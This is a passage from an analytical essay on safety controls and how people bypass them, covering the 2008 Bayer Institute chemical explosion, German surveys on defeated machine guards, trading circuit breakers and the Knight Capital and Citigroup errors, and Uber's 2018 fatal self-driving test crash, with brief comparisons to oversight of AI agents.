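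The heater was too weak for this arrangement. Engineers had first specified 85 °C, found that the methomyl did not break down properly, and added a heater to reach 135 °C. Operators told the Board's investigators that the heater could only reach about 130 °C. Some of them therefore bypassed the temperature interlock during start-ups and opened the valve by hand when the solvent was 5 to 10 degrees too cool. The methomyl's own heat then warmed the vessel the rest of the way. The shortcut caused no explosion when the vessel was already full of hot solvent, and it became a habit.

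Operators did not have the password needed to bypass the interlock, but supervisors commonly stayed logged in during start-ups so that operators could bypass troublesome safety systems.

Bayer had chances to discover this. In 1993, when Rhone-Poulenc owned the plant, an explosion in the same unit killed a worker, and investigators recommended better procedures for bypassing interlocks, including during start-ups. In 2005 a Bayer team reviewed the unit's hazards in 12 days of meetings. The team noticed that operators could make unauthorised changes to the control system, but did not recommend preventing them. Because it also assumed that the interlocks would be on, it concluded that the residue treater needed no further protection.

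### 28 August 2008

In August 2008 the unit was starting up with a new control system and a new residue treater. Many employees were working 60 to 70 hours a week, and the operators had received little training on the new control system for this process. Some measurements now appeared in unfamiliar units, so the operators taped conversion charts to the console.

Missing and broken valves had upset the mixture of solvents, and much of the methomyl stayed dissolved instead of crystallizing. The waste going to the residue treater was up to 40 percent methomyl, nearly twice the usual concentration. Laboratory results from an earlier step showed a problem, but the staff did not review them.

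At about 4 a.m., an operator opened the feed valve by hand. Nobody had filled the vessel with clean solvent or heated it. The temperature interlock was bypassed, and programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed too. The night crew did not tell the day crew that the vessel was filling, so nobody took the daily sample.

That evening the vessel began to warm up. The operator in the control room thought the heater was working, but its steam valve was closed and the heat was coming from the methomyl and a related chemical. At 10:25 pm a pressure alarm sounded. The operator suspected a blocked vent, a familiar problem, and sent two colleagues to look. The vessel exploded at 10:33. One of the two men died at the scene and the other died 41 days later.

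The Board considered the two interlocks the most important protection against such an accident, and either would have kept the valve closed that morning. Bypassing them was a reasonable response by the operators to a bad heater, but it was safe only because of the other steps in the procedure. Once people skipped those steps as well, nothing was left to stop the reaction.

### The tank next door

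A tank about 70 feet from the explosion could hold 37,000 pounds (about 17 tonnes) of methyl isocyanate, or about two fifths of the amount that escaped at Bhopal.

A blanket of woven steel rope around the tank stopped flying debris and shielded the tank from a fire that burned for more than four hours. But the designers of the supporting frame had allowed only for the weight of the blanket and the wind. The 5,700-pound residue treater tore loose and flew in another direction. The Board calculated that if the treater had hit the frame near the top, it might have broken a pipe on the tank and released MIC vapour.

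The MIC tank also had a chiller, backup power, duplicate instruments and an emergency dump tank. Decades of fear about MIC probably help explain why the MIC tank was so much better protected than the waste vessel beside it, which had attracted less attention and was the source of the danger that night.

Even some of the equipment that guarded against an MIC leak had stopped working. An analyser that checked the air for MIC at 16 points in and around the unit had malfunctioned in May and begun giving false readings, and Bayer restarted the unit without repairing it. Managers in the plant's emergency centre did not know this and took the lack of an alarm as evidence that no MIC was escaping, or that the fire was consuming it. Two monitors at the edge of the site were working, but they were more than 800 feet away and could not identify MIC.

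Soon after the explosion, Bayer's commander told the local fire chief that nearby residents did not need to shelter. The county emergency service could not get clear information from the plant and ordered people indoors anyway, about 45 minutes after the blast. The order eventually covered some 40,000 residents. A broken monitor may be worse than none if people believe it works, because they then have a reason not to act.

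### Inspectors who came and went

The post-Bhopal rules applied to this unit. OSHA cited Bayer in 2005 for poor hazard analyses. Bayer certified that it had corrected the problems, and OSHA did not go back to check. Three weeks before the explosion, an internal memo still listed 48 unresolved items from the 2005 review. The EPA evaluated the site three times between 2005 and 2007 and took no enforcement action.

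A lack of inspections was part of the national problem. The EPA's inspector general found that the agency had never inspected or audited 296 of 493 high-risk plants. But the region that includes West Virginia had the highest inspection rate in the country, at 96 percent. More visits alone would probably not have exposed a shortcut that operators used only during start-ups.

The Board preferred the approach of Contra Costa County in California, where county engineers audit refineries and chemical plants every three years and charge the companies for it. Major accidents at the plants covered fell from 11 in 2001 to none in 2009. The decline is encouraging, but the county was judging its own programme, which covered only nine plants. In 2012 a corroded pipe burst at one of the nine, Chevron's refinery in Richmond, and about 15,000 people sought medical treatment because of the smoke.

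The Board urged West Virginia authorities to set up something similar. They had not done so by January 2014, when a storage tank near the state capital leaked into a river and left 300,000 people without safe tap water.

According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, Bayer later settled with the EPA over the explosion, paying a $975,000 penalty and promising about $4.7 million in safety and environmental spending.

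### How Institute gave up MIC

Bayer first tried to limit public discussion of the tank by telling the Board that many of its documents contained information protected under a port security law. Its president later admitted to Congress that the company was motivated partly "by a desire to prevent that public debate" about MIC. Congress then changed the law to forbid such claims.

In 2009, under pressure from residents and Congress, Bayer promised to cut its MIC stocks by 80 percent. It did not rebuild the methomyl unit, and it spent more than $25 million redesigning MIC production. In 2010 it agreed with the EPA to phase out aldicarb, one of the two pesticides it still made from MIC at the plant. In January 2011 it announced that it would stop using MIC by mid-2012, after a final period of production.

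Residents sued to prevent that last run. In February a federal judge temporarily barred Bayer from making MIC (Stride, 2011, *Judge Bars Bayer From Reopening W.Va. Plant For Now*). The company gave up in March, during a court hearing. It gave a commercial reason in its statement, *Bayer CropScience announces decision not to resume MIC production* (2011): because of the delays, it could no longer expect to start production in time for the 2011 growing season. The plant had stored 200,000 pounds of MIC, according to the Center for Public Integrity, which described Bayer as the last major American producer.

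Public fear mattered here, because the residents' lawsuit caused some of the delay. But MIC was removed only after a fatal explosion and more than 26 years after Bhopal, when Bayer was already giving up the products that needed it. Persistent local fear had not been enough to get the chemical removed while it was still profitable.

### How common is bypassing?

Accident reports cannot show whether the bypass at Institute was unusual, because investigators seldom visit plants where a bypass has done no harm. Germany's accident insurers surveyed ordinary workplaces to find out. Their federation, now the DGUV, published the results in 2006 as *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* ("Defeating protective devices on machines").

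In the first part of *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, a 2006 study of metalworking companies by Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 940 people filled in a short questionnaire. About 65 percent were inspectors or company safety specialists, and the rest were other employees and managers attending training courses. On average, they estimated that just under 37 percent of protective devices were defeated, 14 percent permanently and 23 percent temporarily.

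The 37 percent figure is an average of estimates, and nobody counted the devices. Inspectors and safety specialists may remember the bad cases best. The companies' own safety specialists gave a lower estimate, though still nearly a third. A DGUV press statement changed the figure's meaning by applying it to machines instead of protective devices, although a machine can have several such devices.

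For the second part, inspectors recorded 202 cases of defeated safety devices during their normal visits and questioned the operators where they could. Most of the machines were fairly new. Defeating a device took about 12 minutes on average, and in roughly three quarters of cases it needed no special tool or key. The operators often wanted to work faster or see what the machine was doing. Where a device had been defeated for automatic running or for setting up, 30 to 40 percent of the machines had no safe way to do the job with the device working. Operators of the heater at Institute had been in a similar position.

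Management tolerated the practice in almost 60 percent of the cases, and in about 14 percent it expected operators to take part. The operators also thought it much less dangerous than the inspectors did, rating the added danger at 2.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 6, against the inspectors' 4.2. The researchers suggested that people who repeatedly do something risky without being hurt come to believe it is safe. But accidents or near misses had occurred on about a fifth of these machines, though not always because of the defeated device.

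A later survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, drew 839 responses from all kinds of industry between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27 percent of machines, and permanently on 10 percent. The estimate was 22 percent for the chemical industry and 40 percent for wood and metalworking. Most respondents thought the problem had shrunk over the previous decade, but their estimates cannot confirm this because the earlier study covered devices rather than machines. The sample was also self-selected, since the researchers recruited partly through trade fairs and social media.

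Half of the respondents knew of a case where a superior was aware of the practice. Where managers tolerated it, an estimated 33 percent of machines were affected, compared with 23 percent elsewhere. According to EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a French summary of the survey, defeated safeguards cause roughly 10,000 injuries a year in Germany.

Bypassing an interlock on a chemical reactor may require more people to cooperate than bypassing a guard on a lathe, so neither survey shows how often chemical operators do what the operators at Institute did. But both suggest that bypassing is an ordinary habit in well-regulated workplaces, especially where the safeguard makes the job harder and the boss does not object.

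### The Board and the rules in 2026

The Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the Institute explosion, may not survive, because President Trump's budget for 2027 proposes to end its funding. His administrations have made the same request repeatedly since 2017, and Congress had refused every time up to January 2026, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. That month Congress voted the Board $14 million, a little over half of what Bayer spent on redesigning an MIC unit that it never restarted. The American Society of Safety Professionals' *CSB Secures Full FY26 Funding* (2026) reported that the money was to last until 30 September and that the president had signed the bill.

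The EPA has also moved to loosen its accident-prevention rules. The provisions at risk include those that encourage companies to use safer chemicals, require plants to prepare for storms and floods, and let workers stop a job they consider unsafe. The right to stop work might have helped at Institute, where the crew went ahead with equipment that was not ready, but only if someone had recognised the danger. Encouraging safer chemicals may achieve less by itself. The Institute plant's owners studied alternatives to MIC for more than three decades and kept using it.

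## Automated trading and its emergency stops

At Institute, nobody discovered the mistake in the more than eighteen hours between the opening of the feed valve and the explosion. A faulty trading program can ruin its owner in less than an hour. Computers send most stock market orders in thousandths or millionths of a second, so a person watching a screen sees only what a program has already done.

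Trading software resembles AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to take many actions in a row. Both can act faster than people can follow. Their owners also compete on speed, so a check that delays every action puts a firm at a disadvantage. Trading programs are much simpler and should be easier to stop, because they follow instructions that programmers wrote for one narrow task.

### The Flash Crash

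During the Flash Crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, was down nearly 1,000 points before it recovered to close down 348, according to Kelley Drye's *SEC Approves Stock-By-Stock Circuit Breaker Rules* (2010).

Regulators traced the May 6 flash crash largely to a fund manager's program that was selling futures contracts on the S&P 500 stock index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts at first and then sold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the fund manager's program sold even faster, although few long-term buyers were left.

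At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased and prices steadied, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, when the market was already rising. The timing suggests that the pause helped, and a committee could not have ordered it as quickly.

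The selling program was probably not the only cause. American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he intended to cancel.

### The Market Access Rule

Politicians quickly blamed algorithmic traders and urged regulators to clamp down, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Within weeks of the crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, approved a rule that paused trading in a stock if its price moved 10 percent in five minutes. In November 2010 it adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. The SEC (2010) listed both rules among the steps it had taken to prevent another crash.

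But the SEC had proposed the Market Access Rule in January, nearly four months before the crash (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010). The SEC was worried about "naked access", in which brokers let fast-trading customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, with no checks on the way. In its example, a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

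The SEC also cited real mistakes. In 2005 a trader at Mizuho Securities in Tokyo meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen and instead offered 610,000 shares for one yen each. In another case, the exchange sent an American broker alerts that a client was far over its credit limit, but the client kept trading for the rest of the day.

The rule therefore began with specialists who had studied small failures. The crash probably helped them get it adopted. In *Opening Statement at the SEC Open Meeting*, SEC chair Schapiro (2010) cited the 6 May crash as evidence that trouble in one market could spread quickly to others.

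The rule requires a broker to have automatic controls that block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or that appear to be mistakes. The broker must manage these controls itself rather than rely on its customers to police themselves. According to the SEC's *Rule 15c3-5*, a guide for small firms, the broker must also review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

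Checking orders takes time, so a broker that was alone in doing it might have lost its fastest customers to rivals. The rule reduced that pressure by applying to every broker. But it required only that the controls be "reasonably designed", and let each firm build them and decide when to disconnect a faulty system.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American shares. It had been subject to the rule for about a year when, on 1 August 2012, its software began sending unintended orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

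The fault was in a program called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. SMARS still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a counter to determine when it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

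In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the eighth. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake. On the eighth server, the marker would still start Power Peg, which no longer stopped automatically.

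At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system began sending a group of employees emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally did not read them when they arrived.

Before the market opened, Knight had also received 212 small customer orders for the opening auction. Power Peg responded with millions of orders of its own. Over about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

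Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened, but Knight stayed connected while its technicians looked for the cause. One attempted repair was to undo the latest change, which is often a sensible response to a software fault. The technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. This left the old code on all eight servers, so Power Peg started on those seven as well.

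Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute while it was trading. Eleven months later, its parent company combined with another trading firm, GETCO.

### Why Knight's controls did not stop the orders

Most of Knight's checks for mistaken orders came before SMARS. The 212 customer orders passed them because they were legitimate. The error arose after those checks, and nothing compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it. SMARS did limit how far an order's price could be from the market price, but the limit did not apply to these customer orders because they had arrived before the market opened, for the opening auction.

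The rule also required a firm-wide exposure limit that would automatically block further orders, but Knight did not have one. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop trading. If the position grew at a steady rate, it would have passed that limit in about one second.

Knight's main risk-monitoring tool, PMON, showed trades only after they had happened. It sent no automatic warnings, fell behind when trading was heavy, and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. Yet one of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically after large enough losses, so the firm knew how to build such a stop.

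Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. They mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. That October Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on test data by mistake. It fixed that problem but did not ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the required certificate, but because of an unnoticed drafting error it stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule.

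Knight could have disconnected SMARS from the market, but it had no procedure for when technicians should do so. Disconnecting would have interrupted service to customers while rivals stayed open, which gives any broker a reason to try a repair first. If Knight had written a clear rule in advance, the technicians would not have had to make that decision.

The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the Market Access Rule. The fine was tiny compared with the trading loss, and the risk of such a loss had already given Knight a strong reason to be careful. The year 2000 repairs suggested that organisations act well when their own money is at stake. Knight's money was at stake too, but its managers had not foreseen this way of losing it, and they had no known deadline that forced them to look for it.

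### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Two British regulators investigated, and each published a *Final Notice* in 2024. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises their financial soundness.

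The trader meant to sell $58 million of a basket of shares that tracked an index. The order form had one box for the dollar value and another for the number of units, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units, each worth more than $7,600. The trader then checked a field that should have shown the basket's total value. Because a data feed was down, the system used a price of minus one and displayed minus 58 million. The trader was expecting that number, so the check seemed to confirm the order.

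A window then opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Of the 711, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The trader dismissed the other 646, which were soft warnings, with one click. One of these should have shown the basket's total value, but it showed only that the value could not be calculated because of the missing data. A final window showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

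| What happened to the orders | Approximate value |
|---|---:|
| Trader intended to sell | $58 million |
| Trader entered | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended after trading began | $163 billion |
| Citigroup actually sold | $1.4 billion |

Controls that the trader could not dismiss stopped about 94 percent of the order, while the soft warnings stopped none of it. The program also spread its sales over the day, which gave the trader time to notice the error. Even so, Citigroup sold 24 times as much as the trader had intended. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4 percent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

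The trader was careless, but the pop-up window made carelessness more likely. After an earlier incident, in November 2020, a trader on the same desk said that these pop-ups appeared frequently because of problems with market data. People learn to click through warnings that are usually unimportant, and they can learn to do the same with approval prompts for AI agents. Citigroup's auditors had reported in August 2020 that managers were not monitoring how traders overrode soft warnings.

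A hard limit on the total value of a basket would have cancelled the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, but the bank did not install it in London until 11 days after the error.

Citigroup had also weakened an automatic control that suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, staff raised the limit from 5 to 15 percent. Nobody reviewed the new limit until after the error two years later. At 5 percent, the control would have suspended more of the orders.

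Before another incident, in May 2021, Citigroup's engineers had meant to remove only a duplicate check, but a software bug disabled several others without their knowledge. One customer's order then generated more than a million smaller ones, at about 600 a second, before staff stopped it. The exchange noticed the problem first because the disabled checks could not send alerts.

The monitoring staff also missed the 2022 error. The usual monitoring team had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the trader placed the order. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not pass them on. As the market fell, its staff called other desks and checked the news to find out why. A separate team's software filtered out most of the alerts. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had found the mistake and cancelled the order. Nobody replied, and the team followed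 up four hours later.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30 percent discount for settling. The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's controls since 2018. The bank had been fixing many of the problems but had not installed the most useful block.

### Stops for the whole market

A market-wide circuit breaker halts trading on every exchange in a country when share prices fall by a set amount. American exchanges introduced theirs after 19 October 1987, when the Dow fell 22.6 percent in a day. Trading systems could not keep up, and over the next day some exchanges stopped trading while others stayed open. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady argued that planned halts would be better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

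The first version, adopted in 1988, halted trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400, then drops of about 12 and 20 percent. By October 1997 the Dow had more than tripled, but the exchanges had raised the triggers only to 350 and 550 points.

On 27 October 1997 a 4.5 percent fall in the Dow halted trading for half an hour. When trading resumed, the Dow fell to the next trigger within 24 minutes, which closed the market for the day. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), made up of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the main financial regulators, concluded that neither halt had been necessary. Its staff thought investors might have sold faster because they feared the market was about to close.

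The exchanges then raised the triggers to 10, 20 and 30 percent. These proved too high for the 2010 Flash Crash, in which the market fell by less than 10 percent. Even a 10 percent fall would not have halted trading after 2:30 p.m. under the 1998 rules. According to *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* (2020), published by the American stock exchange IEX, the consensus after the crash was that a halt would have been better. Since 2012 the triggers have been falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent in the S&P 500. Each of the first two usually halts trading for 15 minutes, and the third closes the market for the day.

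The new triggers first halted trading in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Falls of 7 percent set them off on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and on the 16th the halt came one second after the market opened. Each halt stopped trading in more than 9,000 stocks and funds. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, however, had to halt its futures by hand after hearing the news on a conference call. This took about a minute, during which traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts.

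The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the circuit breaker had worked as intended in March 2020 and seemed to have calmed the market. The group consisted of exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, with advisers from large trading firms, so it was partly judging its own work. But the S&P 500 never fell 13 percent during market hours, which would have triggered a second halt, on any of the four days when the breaker stopped trading.

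An academic study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, found that prices became more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but that the halts helped stabilise the market overall. Nobody can know how far shares would have fallen without the halts. Critics quoted in Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020) argued that knowing what triggers a halt encourages nervous investors to sell before it happens.

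### China's four-day experiment

China's experience supports the critics of emergency stops. After a stock market crash in 2015, its exchanges adopted a circuit breaker that took effect in January 2016. A 5 percent fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. The index fell through both levels on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. That evening the securities regulator suspended the breaker, saying it had done more harm than good.

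The two triggers were probably too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would trap anyone who had not yet sold. The American triggers of 1997 were less than three points apart, and prices fell through that gap quickly too. The present American gap is six points. But Chinese shares were also falling for other reasons. On 26 January, with no breaker in force, the main Shanghai index fell more than 6 percent.

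### Who decides to stop

A firm that disconnects its own software loses business while its rivals keep trading. It may also be unsure that it is at fault, as Citigroup's staff were when they searched the news for an explanation. A circuit breaker removes both problems, because a published threshold triggers the halt and the firm's rivals have to stop too.

The Market Access Rule is as compulsory as a common stop that applies to every firm, but it leaves each firm to make most of the important choices about its own controls. Knight could decide that its controls were good enough, and Citigroup could raise a limit and forget to lower it. The rule would give the same protection as a common stop only if an outside body set each firm's limits, or at least tested them.

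But market-wide stops cannot replace a firm's own. Knight was buying some stocks and selling others, so its errors partly cancelled out in the indexes. Citigroup's error caused a fall of about 4 percent, which would not have triggered the American breaker. A badly chosen trigger for a market-wide stop also harms everyone in the market, as it did in China.

Another advantage of the American breaker is regular testing. The organisations that distribute market data test it four times a year, and each exchange must take part at least twice. After the halts of 2020, the working group recommended requiring the most important brokers to join at least one test a year and confirm that they could receive the halt messages and resume trading. According to an SEC notice, the New York Stock Exchange proposed in 2022 that participating brokers report any failure to process the messages, and that the exchanges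 send the regulator an analysis of every real halt.

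## Uber's self-driving test car in 2018

A faulty self-driving car can kill someone, and most Americans say they would be afraid to ride in one. In surveys by AAA, the American motoring association, the share of drivers who said they would be too afraid fell from 78 percent in early 2017 to 63 percent that December, according to Korosec's *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018). On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Two months later, AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018) put the share at 73 percent. It also found that 63 percent of adults would feel less safe walking or cycling near a self-driving car.

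The fear has gone up and down since. Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* gives AAA's figures as 55 percent in 2022 and 68 percent in 2023, and InsideEVs reports 61 percent for 2025. Few people are judging from experience. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that only 5 percent of American adults had done so by February 2026.

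Most drivers were therefore already afraid before the crash, and a car that fails to stop is a real hazard. Yet Arizona had almost no rules for testing self-driving cars.

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if needed. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It was night, but the road was dry and had street lights. The car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane, and Herzberg was crossing from the left, where there was no crosswalk.

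| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---:|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg about 350 feet ahead, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software changed this to an unknown object that was standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle, and then predicted that it would travel along the next lane |
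| 1.5 | It detected an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle directly ahead, too close to steer around, and a one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, an alarm sounded, and the software planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software could not work out where she was going. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. Uber had also not programmed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although its operators regularly encountered jaywalkers and Uber trained them to watch for such people.

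Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. When only hard braking could prevent a crash, the software waited, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that would prevent the crash completely. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even though braking hard could have made the impact less severe. Uber's engineers had built into the car a response similar to that of Citigroup's traders, who had learned to dismiss unreliable warnings.

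Removing the delay alone would not have helped much. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, and let it increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. The brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, but the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. If Uber had also removed those limits, the car could have slowed by about 20 mph every second on that road, and would have hit Herzberg much more slowly, if at all.

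### The Volvo's own brakes

The XC90 came with a system that warns the driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. The car disabled this system whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the car's brake module could not prioritize between their commands if both signaled it to brake.

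These were real problems, but Uber and Volvo solved them within nine months of the crash. Uber moved its radars to another frequency, and the two companies worked out which system would have priority. Until then, Uber had tested on public roads without the Volvo system, and the NTSB found that it had not fully replaced that system's functions. AI companies have also switched off safeguards for tests.

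Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 versions the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked steadily in a straight line. The system was also designed for speeds of up to 43 mph, about as fast as the car was going. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results when it drove the same model at a moving dummy with a bicycle on a closed course. The car either stopped in time or slowed down considerably.

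### The operator as a backup

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The operator looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads, including five of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to stop.

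Investigators also blamed Uber for relying so heavily on the operator's attention. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse at it as failures become rarer. This operator had completed the same test loop 73 times in self-driving mode. Uber had a camera pointed at the driver's seat, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber fired nine and retrained nine, but investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash.

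Until the autumn of 2017, each car had carried a driver and a second person who recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to the driver. Few operators would have watched television for 40 minutes with a colleague beside them, even though watching the driver was not the colleague's main task.

Uber had turned off one braking system, restricted another and removed the second operator. Each decision was easier to defend if the remaining operator was alert, so all three depended on that operator's attention, which was a weak safeguard. In 2019 the local prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

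### Was Uber racing its rivals?

In its 19 findings, the NTSB blamed a poor safety culture at Uber's self-driving unit, which had no safety division and no formal safety plan. None of the findings mentions competition. The closest thing to evidence of competitive pressure in the NTSB's report is Uber's statement that using one operator per car let it run more cars.

According to a Business Insider summary of a New York Times investigation, Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles between operator interventions. Waymo, Google's sister company, had reported more than 5,500 miles, and General Motors 1,200. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the rivals' came from California and Uber's came from internal documents about its testing in Arizona, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. The Times reporter, Daisuke Wakabayashi, told Cheddar that Uber was "racing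 to catch up".

The unit was also worried about its survival. Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had considered closing it, according to Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash*. In a later Business Insider investigation, seven current and former employees alleged that the unit's leaders were preoccupied with giving Khosrowshahi a smooth demonstration ride, which may have influenced the decision to restrict emergency braking. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) suggests that Uber dropped the second operator to log more miles and give an impression of progress.

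Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, who ran Uber's self-driving truck operations, emailed executives to warn that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", according to Sherman's *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (2018). The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents over about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit Uber's car. That makes Uber's record look better, but 25 were rear-end collisions, which a car can help cause by braking unexpectedly.

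Falling behind may well have made Uber's managers more willing to give up safeguards. But the evidence for their motives comes mainly from employees' accounts, and the wish to please a new boss would explain much of the same behaviour. Competition did not make the choice inevitable either, since General Motors' self-driving company, Cruise, faced the same competition and used two operators, according to Fortune (2019).

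### Light rules in Arizona

In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company refused to apply for a permit. Uber took the cars to Arizona, where it did not need a permit. A company document later listed a "favorable regulatory environment" among the Phoenix area's attractions, according to *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash*. A state that wants the jobs and prestige of a new industry therefore has a reason to regulate it lightly, even if most drivers are afraid.

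Arizona's 2015 rules required only that someone inside or outside the car be able to direct it if necessary. A new order, issued 17 days before the crash, required companies testing cars with nobody inside to submit a written statement, but the state had no procedure for checking it. Uber's cars carried an operator, so the company did not have to submit one.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg's death. But the state still had not changed its rules when the NTSB finished its report in November 2019, so any other company could test there just as Uber had. Pennsylvania responded more seriously, publishing guidance in July 2018 that drew on the crash and asked companies how they would deal with tired or inattentive operators. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state did so, and officials asked each for more information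 before approving its application.

Federal oversight was also voluntary. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards, invited companies to submit reports on their own safety but did not evaluate them. Only 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California. The NTSB urged NHTSA to make the reports mandatory and to assess whether each company's safeguards were good enough.

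### What Uber changed

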